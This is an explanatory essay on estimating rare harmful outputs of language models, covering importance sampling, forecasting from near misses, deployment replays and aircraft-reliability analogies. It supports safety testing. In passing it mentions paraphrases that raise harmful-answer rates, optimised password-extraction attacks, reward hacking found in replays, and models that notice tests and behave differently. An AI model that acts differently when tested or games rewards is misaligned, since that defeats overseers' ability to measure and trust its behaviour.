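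Larsen also found that one greedy answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of five greedy answers 98.7% of the time, and recommends a single answer at temperature 0. One greedy answer may be enough to learn how a model usually responds, but not whether it ever helps. Angell and colleagues found that greedy answers missed nearly all the requests that the same model would sometimes help with. Both results can hold because Larsen compared each answer with a majority label. If a model refuses 19 times and helps once, that label is "refusal", and a tester who saw one refusal would count as correct.

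Testing a question with only 20 answers also misses most cases where a model rarely helps. If a question has a 1 in 1,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, only 2% of such tests would detect it. Where a model complied at least once in Larsen's test, a user would typically need only about two attempts to get help. That number is low partly because the test mainly detects questions that a model often helps with.

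A higher temperature does not always cause more failures. In Broadwater's tests, GPT-OSS-20B failed on about 8% of answers at temperature 0 and about 3% at 0.8. Most of its failures at temperature 0 were gibberish, which Broadwater counted along with harmful answers.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Angell and colleagues needed more than three million answers per model to fill the table above, which is too many for routine testing. They therefore used importance sampling, an old statistical method for estimating rare events. The tester draws answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the alteration by weighting each answer:

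estimate = (1/n) × Σ h × P/Q

Here P is the probability that the original model would write that exact answer, and Q is the probability that the altered model would. The judge sets h to 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. An answer that the altered model gives 200 times as often as the original gets a weight of 1/200, which corrects for the excess over many draws.

Suppose the original model gives harmful answer A with probability 0.0008, gives harmful answer B with probability 0.0002, and otherwise refuses. Its true rate of harmful answers is 0.001. The altered model gives A 40% of the time and B 20% of the time.

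| Answer | Original model | Altered model | Weight | Expected number in 100 draws | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0008 | 0.40 | 0.002 | 40 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.0002 | 0.20 | 0.001 | 20 | 0.02 |
| Refusal | 0.999 | 0.40 | Not counted | 40 | 0 |

The weights add up to 0.10, and dividing by 100 draws gives 0.001, the true rate. The numbers of A and B would vary from test to test, giving the estimate a standard error of about 9% of the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 125,000 answers to be as precise, and a sample of 100 would contain no harmful answers about 90% of the time.

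The saving is much smaller with a real model than in this example, because a real model can write a harmful answer in a vast number of ways and no altered model makes them all more likely to the same degree. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers, they could estimate the probability of a harmful answer that appears about once in 10,000 tries, while 500 ordinary answers would usually include none. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts, which the researchers tested with 20 harmless but leading questions each. The saving was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

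In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri report a similar saving for a small model, Qwen 3 4B. They point out that developers usually already have versions of a model with less safety training.

### When the estimate fails

Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate if the altered model rarely fails in the way the original usually does. Suppose the altered model in the example gives B half the time but A only once in 100,000 answers. B then has a weight of 0.0004 and A has a weight of 80. A test of 100 draws typically contains about 50 B's and no A, which gives an estimate of 0.0002, a fifth of the true rate. In about one test in a thousand, a single A raises the estimate to 0.8. The average over many tests is still correct, but a tester who runs only one will almost certainly get an estimate that is much too low. If the altered model never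 gives A, the average is too low as well.

A typical test would give the tester no warning, because every weight they see is small. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) stress in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that steady weights on the observed failures can't prove that the altered model covers the unobserved ones.

Long answers make the problem worse because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the altered model makes each token of a 500-token answer 1% less likely than the original does, the answer's weight is (1/0.99)⁵⁰⁰, or about 152. Angell and colleagues found that altering a model more strongly produces more harmful answers but also moves it further from the original, which makes the estimates less stable. They therefore compared many altered versions on a tenth of the requests and chose one that balanced the two effects.

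They checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers to each request, leaving out requests that produced no harmful ones. The check therefore provides little evidence about the lowest estimates, some of which are below one in a million. It is also imprecise for rates near the lowest it can detect. If 10 of 10,000 ordinary answers are harmful, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

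Yang and colleagues tested rarer events, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. They used GPT-2 and a 2.6-billion-parameter model, and chose events whose probabilities they could also estimate independently, such as whether a particular token appears. For events rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the work of making the altered model. The estimates were still rough: with 128 answers from GPT-2, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. An overseer could use such an estimate to tell whether the probability of a failure is closer to one in a million or one in a billion, but not whether it has doubled since the last version.

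### Copying the promising answers

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the original model instead of an altered one. The method starts many answers at once and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it copies the partial answers that seem likely to become harmful, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

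For example, suppose 2 of 100 partial answers have begun to help and 98 have begun to refuse. Each starts with a weight of 0.01. The tester continues the helpful group as 50 copies, which split its total weight of 0.02, so each copy has a weight of 0.0004. The tester continues the refusing group as another 50 copies, which split the remaining 0.98. If only five copies end in harmful answers, all from the helpful group, the estimated chance of a harmful answer is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. If the method is poor at spotting promising answers, the estimate varies more but is still right on average.

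Liu and colleagues compared this method with that of Angell and colleagues on requests to Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 answers per test and averaging five tests. Their estimates were off by 14%, 16% and 26% in three categories of harm, while those from the altered model were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. The comparison is inconclusive. The altered model was meant to give harmful answers more often than the original, but in two of the categories it did not. Two of the harms were also fairly common, at 2.6% and 3.8% of answers. Estimates from five sets of 1,024 ordinary answers would have had standard errors of only about 9%, 7% and 28% in the three categories, so neither method had a clear advantage over asking repeatedly. In another test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts, and the best versions of the new method needed about half as many samples as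 ordinary sampling.

The new method has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after the test. Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story and reused the stories they had already sampled. The estimate from the altered model, which they had tuned to the narrower definition, was 58% too low. Estimates from the new method were off by 1% to 14%. An overseer who expects safety rules to change may therefore prefer to sample from the original model.

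An outside auditor can't easily use either method on a commercial model. Angell and colleagues' method requires the model's weights, and the best versions of Liu and colleagues' method use signals from inside the model. Without the developer's help, the auditor would have to pay for tens of thousands of ordinary answers per question.

### Judges that make mistakes

Nobody can read millions of answers, so these studies rely on automatic judges, and a judge's rare errors can look like rare failures by the model. If a model always refuses but the judge wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000 as harmful, a test that samples 10,000 answers per request will report at least one harmful answer for about 63% of requests.

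The results for Olmo suggest that this did not happen on a large scale in Angell and colleagues' tests. The judge flagged at least one answer on 17.9% of Olmo's requests. If it made mistakes equally often on every request and every model, its error rate can't have been much above 2 in 100,000 answers, and mistakes alone could not have raised Llama-3.1-8B's figure to 74%. But the models may phrase their refusals differently, and some phrasings may be harder for the judge to classify. People would have to read a sample of the flagged answers to settle this, particularly for requests with only one or two.

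How two models compare also depends on what counts as a failure. Broadwater gave four models about 90 safety questions, 100 times each at temperature 0. Gemma 3N E4B gave harmful answers 4 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B. If every answer that should have been a refusal but wasn't counts as a failure, Gemma failed 11 times as often. If gibberish counts too, it failed 2.5 times as often.

### The same request in other words

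Even a precise estimate applies only to one wording of a question. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and then estimated the elicitation probability of each version. The probabilities for the same request often differed by several orders of magnitude. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated chance of about 1 in 8 million of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 28% chance when asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances".

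Ordinary sampling confirmed that the differences were real. The researchers took 100 requests and drew 100 answers to each from Llama-3.1-8B. The original wording produced at least one harmful answer for 11% of the requests, while the most dangerous of 25 paraphrases for each request did so for 61%. A typical paraphrase would change the risk less. Some of the most dangerous paraphrases also changed the meaning slightly. For example, one request was about how to "trick" a shop into giving a refund, and the paraphrase didn't mention trickery.

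Larsen's models and those of Angell and colleagues were also small, and the latter gave only single answers without reasoning at length first. The strongest models of late 2026 are much larger and work through long tasks, so their rates could be higher or lower. For a model of any size, if 10,000 independent answers to one wording contain no harm, the rate for that wording is probably below 3 in 10,000, but the test puts no limit on the rate for a paraphrase. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the risk across many prompts, even for models that testers can reach only through an online service, but such an estimate requires the tester to decide first which prompts to include and how likely each one is.

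## Forecasting rare failures from a small test

If a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 queries, its failure rate is probably below 0.3%. That still allows up to about 3,000 harmful answers in a million queries, and the most popular services receive far more than a million a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that at this scale, behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent in use.

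A count of failures leaves out some of what a test could reveal. Two queries that the model refused count the same, even if one had a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer and the other a one-in-a-billion chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences in probability to forecast how a model will respond to the worst of a much larger set of queries than they tested.

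### Extending a line through the near misses

Their method has five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query, either by sampling many answers or by computing the probability that the model writes one particular harmful sentence.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. Among 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 reaches the highest score, and about one in 100 reaches the tenth highest.
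4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score at least ψ.
5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n reaches, and convert it back to a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

Converting probabilities to scores spreads out the very small ones, which would otherwise all look like zero. It also keeps the forecast between 0 and 100%, because every score corresponds to a probability in that range.

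In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 and the tenth highest is 1 in a million. The other eight in the top ten lie exactly on the line between these two, though real measurements would not. A tester who sampled one answer per query would almost certainly see no failures.

| Share of queries at or above this level | Elicitation probability | Score | Source |
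|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −2.63 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | −1.81 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | −1.41 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 15 | −1.00 | Forecast |

The score rises by about 0.41 with each tenfold increase in the number of queries (here a is about −5.7 and b about −19.5). The worst of a million queries should therefore get a harmful answer about once in 15 attempts, although no query in the test did so more than once in 10,000.

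The forecast depends heavily on the slope. If the highest probability in the test had been 1 in 1,000, with the other scores again on a straight line from 1 in a million, the forecast for the worst of a million queries would be 42%.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples, gives a reason to expect a line. For many distributions, the largest value follows one of three patterns as the sample grows. In one, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of values above a given level falls in nearly a straight line as the level rises. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow this pattern, partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve during training. The analogy is suggestive but doesn't prove the assumption, so the method has to be judged by its results.

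### How good the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 kinds of dangerous information. The researchers divided these queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that simulated deployment. They then compared forecasts from the test sets with the actual values in the larger sets, for two Claude models and their base versions. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because they could compute it without sampling. For comparison, they also used a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

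| Forecast | Average error of the line, in powers of ten | Average error of the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in deployment | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure, with one answer per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. The line's forecast of the worst query was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, which matters because an overseer would usually prefer a false alarm to false reassurance. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries also helped the line more, cutting its error by 0.68 powers of ten, compared with 0.08 for the bell curve.

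Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the line's forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten. If this figure and the average error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. In that case, most forecasts had errors well below the average, and some were almost useless.

Forecasts were more accurate in a smaller experiment closer to real use, with an average error of 0.17 powers of ten. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for useful instructions. The probabilities were larger in this experiment, so forecasts had less room to miss by many powers of ten. The method also worked fairly well for less hostile queries. On multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being switched off, the line's average error was 0.06 powers of ten, compared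 with 0.12 for the bell curve.

The researchers acknowledge several limits. A line fitted to ten values depends on which queries are in the test, and a small test may not reach the part of the distribution where the line is straight. The deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, and their queries came from the same source as the test queries, whereas real attackers can change their queries after seeing how a model responds.

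### A kind of query the test never included

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines the sources of these errors, one of which pushes forecasts upwards. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,000 score, but that score is on average somewhat rarer, when rarity is measured on a logarithmic scale. Scores therefore seem to rise faster with the number of queries than they actually do, which may be one reason Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low.

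A more dangerous error arises when deployment contains a rare kind of query that the test lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on prompts labeled "toxic" in WildChat, a public collection of real user chats. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models they tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast from a test of 250 prompts was about one sixty-third of the highest probability among the next 2,050.

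They created the same problem deliberately in a game where a model must keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks that a computer had optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the scores of the ordinary prompts can't predict how the model will respond to the optimised ones.

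Schwarzer and Niekum change the model rather than the forecasting formula, because a better formula would not help if the scores on common prompts carry no information about the scores on rare ones. During training, they repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test and a large deployment, forecast the worst scores, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. In the password game, this reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60.

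A model can become more predictable and less safe at the same time. In a trial without safeguards, the squared forecasting error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing a password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The researchers therefore let a query's score influence training only when doing so would lower that score. With this rule, the highest probability of a leak fell by about 40 powers of ten.

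A model could also learn to lower its score without becoming safer, because the score covered only the first token of the reply. To check this, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model before training and another 8,064 after. The original model revealed the password in 388 replies, including 170 after the first token, and the trained version revealed it in none. For the WildChat prompts, they used a gentler form of training that barely changed the model, and the squared error fell by a factor of 3.2. They have not tried the method on models larger than 8 billion parameters.

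### Estimating what a search cannot find

Research on this problem began with much smaller models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested ways to estimate how often a random input would make a model choose a particular token. The models had one, two or four layers and ran at temperature zero, and the chosen tokens had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to work.

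Some of the methods used importance sampling, which required searching for inputs that produced the token. Others extrapolated from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The best of these split each record of activations into two parts and paired every first part with every second part, which can turn 65,000 records into over four billion artificial ones. The resulting estimate is accurate only if the two parts vary independently. Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation in these experiments.

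Wu and Hilton still see a need for extrapolation because a search can fail completely. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) returned to the same task in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They found that searches often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as zero, while the pairing method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Their new method was more accurate in two of the three models and about equal in the third, when overestimates and underestimates count as equally bad. If underestimates are much worse, as they may be when looking for catastrophic failures, the pairing method can be the better choice.

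Like their method, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* approaches a rare event in stages. It measures how often a model writes extremely long answers. The test starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the longest answers, varies them to find more prompts whose answers are at least as long, and repeats. If a tester keeps the top tenth twice, and 30 of the final 100 answers are long enough to count as extreme, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. The study obtained estimates for models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 answers. But its prompts are artificial strings of tokens, so the estimates can help compare models but not predict how often real users will see such long answers.

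Two other studies reduce the computation needed to measure each probability. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses importance sampling to test a model more often on the inputs it tends to get wrong. For models that fail on 0.1% to 0.01% of inputs, its standard errors were about 1% of the failure rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million answers to match that precision at the 0.01% rate.

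Angell and colleagues applied extreme value theory to their importance-sampling estimates. They used 30% of their 7,725 paraphrased requests to forecast the risk from the other 70%. They divided the paraphrases at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both groups. The test therefore did not show whether the forecast would hold for a new kind of request.

### Replaying real conversations

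A developer can make a test resemble real use by taking the queries from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, cut each one off after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers run the same checks on the new model's real conversations to see whether the forecast was right.

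Across several GPT-5 models, the replay forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the true rates. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that misbehaviour rates would stay the same as the previous model's. But for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay forecast was closer than that assumption.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. If the environments had matched perfectly, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

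Replays also can't reveal very rare behaviour. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, or 30 replies in a million. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents replays as an addition to targeted tests and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail.

### One failure in a billion hours

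Aircraft engineers met the same problem decades earlier. Some safety-critical equipment in airliners must have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. To show this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous operation.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli worked through a similar example at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but manufacturers can rarely afford to test more than ten.

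They also considered whether extrapolating from a straight line could shorten the wait. In an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had fixed one bug and on 0.08% after six. On a logarithmic scale, the decline was roughly a line. Extending it suggests that the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but testers would need about 340,000 years just to find the 23rd bug. Jones and colleagues avoid this wait because they can forecast a failure without first observing it, but they have to assume that a line continues beyond their data.

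Butler and Finelli note an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a month in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers can reach the target in about 16 days. Developers can also test language models faster than aircraft because they can run many copies at once. Three billion short answers without a failure would be enough to show a failure rate below one in a billion per answer, and a large company could conceivably generate that many.

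Every answer would then have to be judged correctly. Even one false alarm per 10,000 safe answers would leave people about 300,000 false alarms to check. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make this point about software in general in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They write that faster computers have made much longer tests possible, but that the remaining doubt is then about the test equipment and the method of judging results.

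Littlewood and Strigini began their argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), which examined testing, records of past bug fixes, backup systems and good engineering practice. Each can support a claim of reliability, but even combined they often fall several powers of ten short of what the most critical systems require. Society can then do without such a system, accept it with limited confidence, or openly set a less demanding target. In their 2011 article, they add that they never proposed a fixed numerical limit. How much reliability anyone can establish depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required.

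Very reliable systems are still possible. *A brief update on inevitable doubt* (Strigini, 2025), a set of slides, points out that scheduled air travel is remarkably safe. It also recalls that Littlewood began asking in the 1980s how Airbus had turned a requirement, the one-in-a-billion figure for its electronic flight controls, into a claimed fact. A long record of safe flights can support such a claim afterwards, but passengers on the first flights have to rely on something else.

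### What the numbers take for granted

A bound or forecast from a test applies to later use only under three conditions:

- The queries come from the same distribution in the test and in use, and the model and its software stay the same.
- The results are independent of one another, or the calculation allows for the ways in which they are related.
- The model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

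Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, stresses that a failure rate depends on the pattern of use as well as on the program. Two people using identical software can see different failure rates because one of them often enters something that triggers a fault. The pattern of use can also change over time. When Schwarzer and Niekum tested a model in the password game against only the mildest kind of attack and then deployed it against the others, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

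Related results can make a test much weaker than its size suggests. If 1,000 queries consist of 20 requests with 50 slight variations each, and the model treats all variations of a request alike, the test has only 20 independent results. If the model never fails, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 14% instead of 0.3%.

Language models can also break the third condition. Williams and colleagues note that models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently. Models showed signs of this about as often in the replayed conversations as in real use, and more often in traditional tests. An agent that could choose its own failure rate would break the assumptions behind all these bounds, because its test results would no longer limit how often it fails in use.

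### Random failures and triggered failures

Even when all three conditions hold, an overseer has to decide whether to repeat the same inputs or try new ones. The better choice depends on the kind of failure. For example, two agents might each receive 1,000 possible inputs equally often and fail once in 1,000 uses on average. Agent A has a 0.1% chance of failing each time, whatever the input. Agent B always fails on one input and never on the others.

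| Test | Chance of seeing A fail | Chance of seeing B fail |
|---|---|---|
| One input, 10,000 runs | Over 99.99% | 0.1% |
| 100 inputs, 100 runs each | Over 99.99% | 10% |
| All 1,000 inputs, one run each | 63% | 100% |

Repeating inputs soon exposes A's failure, but ten thousand runs on 100 inputs miss B's nine times out of ten. The option in the last row is rarely practical, because real agents have far too many possible inputs to try them all. In an example from Schwarzer and Niekum, one prompt in a hundred million leads a model to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably miss this failure, but it would occur about a hundred times in ten billion prompts in real use.

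The line through the highest scores doesn't help with B either. All 999 inputs other than the fatal one have an elicitation probability of exactly zero, so a test without the fatal input contains no near misses to forecast from. The method of Jones and colleagues can work only if some tested queries come closer to failure than others.

The aircraft software that Butler and Finelli describe fails as B does. A given input in a given state always produces the same result, and failures seem random only because the inputs arrive unpredictably. A language model behaves the same way if it runs at temperature zero on a fully deterministic server, so rerunning a query cannot reveal a failure that the first run missed.

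Overseers can look for triggers as red-teamers do, by searching for inputs that make an agent fail. Such a search shows that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. Jones and colleagues warn that overseers may find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, or miss common ones by trying the wrong inputs.

The number of faults a search finds is also a poor measure of reliability. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM programs in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.
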